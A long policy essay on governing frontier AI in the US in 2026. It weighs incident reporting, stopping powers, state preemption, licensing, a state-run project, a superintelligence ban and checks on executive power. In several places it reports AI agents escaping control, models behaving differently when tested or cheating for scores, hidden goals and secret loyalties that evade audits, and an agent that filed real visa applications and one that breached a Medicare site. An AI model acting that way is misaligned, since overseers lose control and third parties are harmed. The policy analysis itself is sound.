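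Supporters can reply that a power to shut down a company's main product ought to be hard to use, and that mandatory reports would deal with smaller events. The weakness of a narrow power is that a dangerous programme may never make catastrophe look imminent. An agent that secretly tampered with its successor's training would cause no immediate damage, and officials might be unable to show that any was close.

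If developers had to report every escape, they could respond by making models that do not try to escape, or accidentally train models to escape only when nobody is watching. The Canary essay points out that both would reduce the number of reports. It still recommends starting reporting now, because today's models misbehave openly and later ones may not.

### Whether the power works fast enough

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks for it, but the steps before that are slower. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator has to finish an assessment and report it, and then Commerce has to prepare a case, which could take days even if everyone worked quickly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the whole run took less than three hours.

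The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act at first without a judge, but the secretary would still need to learn of the danger, and a developer has up to three days to report an incident. Neither proposal could stop an agent that is already breaking out, which only the developer or whoever runs the computers can do. The government could block a dangerous model's release or keep it from going back into use, and a delay of a few days matters less in those cases.

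The House bill allows fast action because, except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. The developer could ask Commerce for a hearing, but the secretary who issued the order would decide the outcome. A mistaken order could therefore keep a company's model offline for up to 45 days. Anthropic's draft avoids this problem, but a judge with little technical knowledge would have to decide quickly on evidence that comes mostly from the company and its evaluator. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary act at once and requiring a judge to confirm the order within a few days.

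### Whether the draft protects its author

Some clauses in the draft clearly suit Anthropic. One would prevent agencies other than Commerce from suspending a model. The Trump administration barred the company from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company published its June framework while it was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares.

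Anthropic can answer that the duties would apply to its own models and that it wants fines that grow with a company's revenue. The revenue and spending thresholds would spare start-ups, which weakens Sacks's complaint that big firms use rules to keep small ones out. The House bill has a similar bar on other agencies and explicitly includes the president, so the idea also appeals to legislators who have no models to protect. But the House bar covers only actions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so an agency with another legal basis, such as export control, might still be able to act.

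According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The evidence supports him on the power to stop a model, because Anthropic's draft gives fewer grounds for using that power and requires the government to win in court first. Anthropic's draft is stronger on whistleblowers.

### The dispute over state laws

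All three proposals would override some state laws. This override has divided people who otherwise agree that developers should have to report incidents, partly because some states already require such reports.

The June discussion draft would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing it. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI safety bill died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. He told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

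The FRONTIER Act narrowed its override of state laws to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but dropped the three-year limit. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The sponsors aimed the override at safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

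Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that companies need one national standard and that conflicting state rules hurt small firms most. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also thinks a single set of light rules would protect competition. The argument about small firms is weaker for frontier safety laws, which mostly affect a few very large developers. Schruers's group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

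Opponents worry about losing state protections and getting little in return. The Canary essay warns that a court could strike down the federal transparency rules, perhaps on free-speech grounds, but leave the override of state laws in place, so states couldn't fill the gap. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Anthropic has, in a sense, taken both sides. In June it wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", and its October draft would override some state laws in exchange for a federal one.

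On 19 November Trahan's office proposed a compromise called floor preemption, in which federal rules would set a minimum and states could keep more protective laws. This would remove the states' main objection but could leave companies with the patchwork of state laws they want to avoid. Trahan's office had not released the revised text by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

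## The case for licences, a state-run project or a ban

Mandatory reporting and a narrow stopping power both leave the decision to build with the developer, so officials usually step in only once a dangerous model exists. Some critics think this is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Some of them want to require developers to get a government licence, others want the state to run the most dangerous work itself, and a third group wants to ban that work.

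The case for licences, a state-run project or a ban depends on how loss of control would unfold. If small incidents came first and slowly became more serious, officials would have time to see the trend and pass stronger laws. If an AI system could hide its aims until nobody could stop it, the first serious report might come too late. The incidents of 2026 were early warnings, but a sudden failure is still possible.

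### Licences

Supporters of licensing often compare AI with medicines and nuclear power. In the United States, a drug company must convince the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and the agency can also block the human trials that come first. Checks on nuclear power start even earlier, before construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally issued one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, and its inspectors work full time at the plants.

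Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to find that a model was dangerous, so a developer could carry on while officials were unsure. A licensing law would put the burden of proof on the developer, which would have to show that the model was safe, probably through a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence). If officials were still unsure, the developer would have to wait.

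Nuclear licensing is a better precedent than drug approval for preventing loss of control of AI, because a reactor's builder needs permission before anything dangerous exists. But AI regulators would lack the kind of evidence that both systems rely on. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave, and drug trials measure effects on thousands of patients. Nobody can yet predict an AI model's behaviour as reliably, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

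Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called for licensing of advanced models in a 2023 outline for AI legislation. Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is milder. It would create a mandatory testing programme in the Department of Energy for any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused to take part or comply could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

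The department would test a model and give the developer a report, but this is not quite a licence, because a company that had cooperated could still release a model that did badly. The ban on release also would not cover internal use, since the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody. The duty to cooperate starts earlier, because anyone who takes steps to begin a large training run counts as a developer. Officials could therefore examine a model before release but could not stop the company from using it internally.

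The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it covers any system operating beyond the scope its designers intended, including a cooking chatbot that gives legal advice. A minister reading the programme's results would need to know how many cases were of that kind.

The bill could lead to licensing later. Within 360 days of it becoming law, the energy secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements and automated monitoring of AI hardware.

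The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that its sponsors were still pressing for a vote a year later. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. The Office of Sen. Blackburn also included the same Energy Department programme in a summary of her own AI legislation.

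Hawley has since focused more on liability. In October he and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their AI agents if they knew of the danger and failed to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

For licensing to work, a leader would have to know who was planning a large training run, which probably means tracking chips and data centres. The government would need testers as skilled as the developers' own, and a standard of proof they could apply to systems nobody fully understands. The leader would also have to be willing to refuse licences, because approving every application would achieve little except delay. Refusing is hard when a company has already spent billions of dollars on chips and a foreign rival might benefit.

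The usual objection to licences, which Sacks shares, is that they entrench incumbents. Large companies have reinforced this concern by asking for licensing themselves, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did before a Senate committee in May 2023. Hawley is also wary of the industry's influence. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that in September he rejected any plan to give AI companies an antitrust exemption or a role in writing the rules.

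Supporters reply that a high computing threshold leaves start-ups alone, because few companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold works only while dangerous capabilities require that much computing. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with less, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering dangerous models. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Lowering the threshold would also bring in some of the smaller firms that supporters promise to spare.

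Licensing can entrench established developers, but this mainly harms competition, and licensing could still prevent a catastrophe. The shortage of reliable tests is a bigger problem, because a regulator that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one will either approve both or block both.

### A state-run or state-directed project

Others doubt that private companies should control the most powerful AI systems, even under licence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential case for this view in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, but thought the government might work through contracts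 with existing companies, much as the Pentagon does with weapons makers.

Aschenbrenner argued for a government project partly because he thought that Chinese spies could steal model weights and research secrets from AI companies, and that no start-up could defend itself against a determined state. A government project could vet its staff, work at secure sites and keep its methods secret. He also wanted decisions about such a powerful technology to go through a public chain of command instead of resting with a chief executive. Finally, he expected AI systems to start automating AI research, which could make progress very fast. A single project with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead to work on safety, whereas companies in a close race could not.

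The last point is the most persuasive, because a single command would remove, at least inside the country, the rivalry that Anthropic blamed for dropping its pledge to pause. The security argument is good on theft but weaker on loss of control. An isolated site would make escape harder, but the project would probably hire the same researchers and use the same training methods, so its models could learn to cheat for high scores as companies' models do.

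In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The executive branch would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, which would do the building under state direction. The defence secretary would give the work top priority for supplies. The recommendation did not explain how the government would keep control of what was built.

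Later proposals have been more cautious or more limited. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would ask the Energy Department to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Nationalisation would be an emergency measure rather than a way to speed up AI development. President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, but the mission's purpose is to use the Energy Department's supercomputers and data for scientific research.

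Some critics suspect that AI companies want a state-funded "Manhattan Project II" because they cannot make enough money privately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*. The article does not name these critics, and Anthropic's $1.5 trillion flotation suggests that private money is still available.

A leader who wanted a state project would need good intelligence about China, since racing makes sense only if China is also racing and is close. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the commission in 2024 for offering little evidence that Beijing was racing to build AGI. The leader would also need money from Congress, legal authority over the companies and the cooperation of researchers, many of them foreign nationals who could not easily get security clearances. Above all, the leader would need advisers outside the project who could say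 that it should stop.

The main danger is that a national project would speed up the race it was meant to win. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would respond if the United States tried to gain a permanent advantage, and might hurry their own programmes or sabotage the American one. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Soviet spies infiltrated it despite the secrecy, and what they learned helped Moscow test its own bomb in 1949.

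Aschenbrenner would answer that China will compete anyway, and that a clear American lead would let Washington offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build dangerous systems. That might work if the lead were large and obvious to both sides. But Sacks estimated in June that the lead was six to nine months, and a rival that close behind would have good reason to keep trying.

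A state project would also leave the government overseeing itself. The president would have to judge whether the project was too dangerous while wanting it to succeed, and secrecy would keep out most independent testers and journalists. Congressional committees and inspectors general could still oversee it, as they do other secret programmes. But the project would also need separate bodies to run and regulate it from the start. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A national AI project would also need checks on how a president might use the systems it built.

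### A ban on superintelligence

Supporters of a ban think nobody, including the state, should build AI that far exceeds human abilities before anyone knows how to control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has argued this for years. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue that developers cannot be sure what goals a model ends up with, because they train models rather than writing their goals line by line. A system much more capable than people, and with different goals, would have reason to resist shutdown and take resources that people need to live. Engineers usually improve a technology by learning from its failures, but humanity might not survive the first failure of a superintelligence.

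Many AI researchers think Yudkowsky and Soares are far too certain of extinction, but even a modest chance of it could justify a ban. It is harder to judge whether a ban would work.

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently outlaw systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

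The bill would also pause development and introduce licensing. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, would stop immediately. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Because the pause has no fixed end date, a president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, while one who disliked the law could end it sooner by filling them quickly and writing weak rules.

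Unlike the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, this one covers internal use. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order companies to modify dangerous systems, disconnect them from the internet or disable them.

Some current employees of AI companies support Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The article described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and the Democratic majorities that take over in January may not favour a ban either.

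The bill's wording is also a problem. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill also prohibits any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would outlaw leading models already in use. Its criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a developer could be punished without intending to break the law.

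The sponsors can reply that a ban has to apply before superintelligence exists, because afterwards there might be nobody able to enforce it. Casar said the bill would halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. But if the aim is to shut down current models, the bill should specify which ones, especially when people could go to prison for guessing wrong. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. That would be easier to defend, though Reason notes that the current bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

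A domestic ban would not bind China or any other country. Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control, and notes that Ronald Reagan negotiated a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Industry leaders have also said they might slow down if others did. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" on that condition, and reports that Hassabis would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. A ban would therefore depend on verifying that others had paused.

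*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, proposes a way to verify limits on AI development. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, and monitored smaller ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The agreement would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer.

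A leader would therefore have to know where almost all the world's advanced AI chips were and what their owners were using them for. Chips are easier to track than ideas because a handful of factories make the most advanced ones, and large data centres use so much electricity that satellites and power records can help to find them. Arms control has also dealt with deep distrust. The 1987 treaty that Reagan signed let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites.

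Missiles are easier to check than AI training, though, because an inspector who finds a data centre still has to work out whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running an ordinary service. Better methods could also let a country train a dangerous model on fewer chips, which is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well. Research would be much harder to check, because a small team can do some of it privately.

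Under an international ban, leaders would have to decide what to do about a country that refused to join or cheated. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Few leaders would threaten a nuclear-armed state with that, so a ban would probably need China's willing participation as well as good inspections.

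## The case for limiting the executive's own power

Licences, a state-run project, a ban and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would each give the executive branch more power over AI. A fourth group fears that a president who knew more than anyone else about advanced AI, and who could halt any company's work, might use that knowledge and power to punish opponents or stay in office.

Supporters of limits on executive power include AI risk researchers, constitutional lawyers and libertarians. They disagree about how much power government should have over AI companies, so they want different safeguards.

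### How AI could concentrate power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, give the fullest version of the argument. They start from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can drag their feet, and workers can strike. In 2024, South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* credits with probably preventing something worse. AI could remove this protection in several steps:

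1. AI systems become good enough to replace soldiers, officials and researchers, and competition with rival states pushes governments to use them.
2. A leader insists that these systems obey him personally. Davidson and colleagues call this singular loyalty. They imagine a president who orders AI systems across the executive branch to put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks.
3. Someone may also build in a secret loyalty, so that a system passes its tests but serves one person's interests later.
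4. A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves, perhaps on national security grounds.
5. Those people use their advantage in hacking, propaganda, surveillance and legal strategy to weaken the courts, the legislature and the opposition until nobody can remove them.

A president with the power to stop AI programmes could reach the fourth step without building anything, by halting every project except one he controlled. Davidson and colleagues note that national security could be a plausible excuse for restricting a leading project's competitors.

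The full argument depends on AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design and political strategy. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought this could plausibly arrive within five to ten years. Models have improved quickly since then, but no government has replaced its army or civil service with them. Coups are rare in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high", but they illustrate it with invented scenarios and make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. Gradual erosion of democracy is easier to imagine, because it has already happened without advanced AI in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland.

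Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, thinks much of the danger requires no further breakthrough. He wrote that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026). In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) explains that presidents struggle to direct millions of employees and lack the staff to enforce every law. AI could do both jobs, which would let a president strictly enforce laws that Congress never expected anyone to enforce fully.

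He also worries about emergencies. Suppose a foreign state used AI to attack the power grid, and the president responded by monitoring all network traffic. The attack might be over in 48 hours, but the monitoring could continue. Congress would struggle to object because of what the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box", an AI system that nobody can fully explain inside a programme that officials keep secret.

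The US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Congress cannot tell from this count how many of the systems have replaced someone who might have refused an unlawful order.

### Safety powers as favours and punishments

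Sceptics of regulation worry that an official who can delay or withdraw a model can reward friendly companies and punish others. This worry does not depend on future AI capabilities.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary terms of the June order. But he objected that it set no clear criteria for a covered frontier model and gave officials a say in which trusted partners got early access (Brown, 2026, *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?*). He told Fortune that leaving so much to the NSA's director was a "dangerous precedent". Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, fears "misalignment by design", meaning the merging of government priorities with private innovation.

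According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The article argues that the executive can withdraw a model without meeting any threshold, publishing its reasons or allowing an appeal. A president could therefore call a model dangerous when his real complaint was that it was "too woke". Since much of what models produce is speech, that would raise First Amendment problems.

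The other concern is favouritism, which also worries people who want stronger regulation. The Brennan Center, a legal policy group, points out that AI developers can appeal directly to President Trump, and that some made sizable donations to him or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the center asks Congress to create an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them.

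Events in 2026 give the sceptics some support. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally abused its power when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The ruling also shows that a company can turn to the courts, contrary to what the Cato article suggests. Still, Anthropic could afford to sue, and a smaller company might have given in.

The sceptics' argument is weaker as a case against passing any law. The executive can already use export controls and government contracts against a company, and no AI statute sets out when it may do so for safety. A narrow law could add the threshold, written finding and route to court that the Cato article says are missing. But a new law would help only if it also restricted the existing powers. The FRONTIER Act does this only partially, because it might leave export controls untouched.

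### The checks they propose

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wants public standards for evaluating models. Regulators of medicines and vehicles use published criteria and keep records that courts or outside experts can eventually examine. The June order's test, by contrast, is secret. Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But officials could publish the level of harm that triggers action and the procedure for deciding without revealing the test.

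Written reasons matter because a judge needs something to review. Rozenshtein notes that courts usually defer to presidents who cite an emergency or national security. One exception is the 1952 *Youngstown* case, in which the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills. A court is more likely to step in if officials have had to state their evidence and the legal test they applied.

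Hickok points out that the June order does not require an unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, calls the result a "structural accountability gap". In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a collection by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, he warns that Congress and the operators of critical infrastructure will have to act on assessments they cannot verify.

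Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing information about a model's capabilities and uses with several executive officials, legislators from all major parties, government testing institutes and independent auditors, so that a president could not rely on being the only one who knew. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers, and Forethought proposes letting staff in national security agencies take their concerns to Congress.

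Other checks apply to the AI systems the state uses. Davidson and colleagues propose that these systems follow the law even when a leader tells them otherwise, and that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Armed forces would also buy from several suppliers whose systems came from different AI developers, so that a loyalty hidden in one developer's AI could not spread to every weapon. Forethought adds that agencies should log their use of AI as federal records, and that software should flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee.

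Secret loyalties are hard to detect. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which auditors searched a model for a hidden objective. Those with access to its training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. A government that bought a model without seeing how the developer had trained it could therefore miss a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues think company executives are the people most likely to plant one, so checks on the president alone would not cover the likeliest source.

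This is why they want more government oversight of developers, and they disagree with the libertarians about this. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) recommends training models to respect liberty, because privacy activists have long argued that nobody can trust governments to obey their own rules. That approach works only if every capable supplier adopts it. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *From Oversight to Coercion*, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, OpenAI agreed within hours to replace it. A law on what the state may use AI for would apply whichever company it chose.

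### What each check costs

Every check takes time or gives more people access to sensitive information. Davidson and colleagues concede that badly designed rules could slow work, making the rules easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. Forethought admits that its rules might delay the government's adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition.

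| Check | What it costs | How to reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Developers and foreign states learn what officials look for | Publish thresholds and procedures; keep test questions secret |
| Reasons in writing | Hours or days of legal work; may expose intelligence sources | Issue a short public notice with a classified annex for judges |
| Court review | Delay; judges may lack technical knowledge | Let the order start at once; require a judge to confirm it within days |
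| Notice to Congress | Leaks, and partisan use of the information | Tell a few leaders from both parties first |
| Several bodies informed | More targets for spies; conflicting advice to developers | Give all of them the evidence, but let one give orders |
| Whistleblower protection | False alarms and exposed secrets | Provide a secure channel to cleared investigators |
| Audits for hidden loyalties, and several suppliers | Slower and dearer purchases; auditors see valuable training data | Start with weapons, surveillance and law enforcement |

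Sharing information about a dangerous capability is less risky than sharing the capability itself. A legislator doesn't need access to a model to learn that it can hack power companies. Davidson and colleagues would not share military capabilities widely, but they would never limit a dangerous capability to a single person or group.

Published rules have another drawback that is harder to avoid. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) examines agencies that use AI to make administrative decisions, and warns that a later government could study stable criteria and repeatable checks and work around them. The same could happen with criteria for stopping a model. Secret criteria would be worse, though, because a president could change them without anyone noticing.

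Some checks also make loss of control over AI less likely. An AI system with a secret loyalty, or one that has developed its own hidden goals, would behave well in tests and act differently later. Audits of training data, logs of internal use and information shared among several bodies could help expose either problem. Whether to centralise development is a harder choice. Davidson and colleagues accept some of the arguments for a single project but would avoid one unless it were necessary to reduce other risks.

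### When there are only hours to act

The strongest objection to limiting the executive's power is that a loss of control may leave no time for judges and committees. In the incident that OpenAI ended within three hours, a court would probably not have had time to rule. But the president could not have acted in time either. It is the developer's job to interrupt an agent that is breaking out, and none of the checks on the executive need delay that.

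Limits on executive power can still let officials act first and justify themselves afterwards. American surveillance law already works this way. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a warrant, but must apply to a special court within seven days. Legislatures can also move fast when they have to. South Korea's National Assembly voted to end martial law less than three hours after the president declared it in December 2024.

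Hadshar doubts that such examples will carry over. She argues in an interview that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that a leader with a vast AI workforce might get around them. Forethought proposes giving legislators and judges their own AI tools. With or without such tools, governments need to set up most of the checks in advance, since auditing an AI system for hidden loyalties is of little use once it is running an army.

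The main safeguard for emergency powers is an expiry date. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes clauses that automatically shut down emergency AI systems, along with independent boards that can revoke permission to use them. An expiry clause has to cover the systems as well as the declaration of emergency, or the monitoring in Rozenshtein's example would continue after the declaration expired.

An expiry date does little to limit a power that its holder can renew alone. A national emergency in the United States lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely do. More than 40 were in force when Rozenshtein spoke in October 2025. Congress can vote to end one, but the president can veto that decision. In Britain, emergency regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. The British rule is the better model for AI because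 the leader needs other people's approval to keep the power.

The FRONTIER Act falls between the two. The commerce secretary would have to make a new finding to renew a final order, but nobody outside the executive would have to approve the renewal. Requiring a judge or Congress to approve each one would be a small burden in a real emergency, when the evidence ought to be strong.

Even a temporary power can have lasting effects. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI systems fully automate AI research. If that is roughly right, a president who halted every developer except one company or a state project for 45 days, the limit for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, could give the exempt developer a lead that rivals might never close. A stop order should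 therefore apply equally to every model that poses the same danger, including models the government is using.

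## What a leader needs to know and what the rules require

Whichever approach a government takes, it can act only on what its leaders know. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, thinks "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies can keep the government informed without holding development back, according to MeriTalk (2026). Critics think leaders know far too little. In a letter published in September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group and other organisations told Senate leaders that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do (ARI, 2026).

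One way to test these claims is to start with the decisions a leader might face, work out what information each one requires, and check which rules provide it.

### What each decision needs

To have a say before a large training run begins, officials need to know when it will start, how much computing it will use and what the developer expects the model to be able to do. They also need to know whether the site can prevent the model from escaping or being stolen. Companies know most of this well in advance because they have to reserve the chips. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An official who knew the original date and the reasons for the delay would have learned a good deal about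 how Anthropic rated the risk.

To restrict internal use, a leader would need to know more about the company, specifically which dangerous capabilities the model has and how much of the company's AI research it carries out. *When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), described AI systems as already "increasingly integral parts of the research pipeline" at leading companies in January.

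The leader would also need to know what the agents can reach. A model on an isolated machine is less dangerous than the same model with passwords, internet access and permission to edit the code that trains its successor. In one Anthropic test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A list of the websites open to that model would have shown before the test began that it could reach the real form.

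Past incidents and near-misses matter here too, because they show whether the company's controls work in practice.

Before delaying a release, a leader should see test results with the model's safeguards on and off. The leader should also know whether a rival already sells something equally capable, since a delay would then achieve much less. The leader also needs to know the developer's estimate of the risk and any disagreement among its staff. OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected incident, and it aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. But OpenAI's own safety and alignment teams review what employees flag, so an official outside the company still depends on their judgement.

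Officials need less information to warn the public, but they need it sooner. They need to know what happened, whether it is still happening, who could be harmed and what those people can do about it. They also need to know whose system was responsible, which can be hard to establish from the victim's side. A government can warn people on preliminary facts and correct them later. OpenAI has accepted this point about its own conduct. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company apologised to Australia for completing an internal investigation before sharing early findings about its agent's breach of a Medicare website.

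A leader may call another government because an agent has harmed someone in that country, or because that country's own programme looks dangerous. In the second case, the leader needs to know how advanced the programme is and whether the country has stolen model weights. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who covers AI risk, argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that China may be stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. This is his opinion, so a leader should want the intelligence agencies' assessment of it.

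Developers cannot reliably report on foreign rivals. Government testers can examine models that Chinese companies have released, as the American testing centre did with DeepSeek's in 2025, but those tests show little about models that a rival keeps for internal use. To learn about those, a leader depends on spies, intercepted communications and whatever the other government chooses to share.

The five decisions therefore depend on eight kinds of information:

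- planned training runs
- dangerous capabilities
- the share of AI research done by AI
- what agents can access
- the security of model weights
- incidents and near-misses
- the developer's own risk estimate, including staff dissent
- rivals' progress

### What the rules require

The United States once required companies to report large training runs, including planned ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about ongoing or planned training of any model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to report how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters'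 location and computing power.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly filings that would also cover work planned for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025. The order required companies to report on planned training runs, the security of their model weights and some dangerous capabilities, but not on control incidents or how they used AI in their own research.

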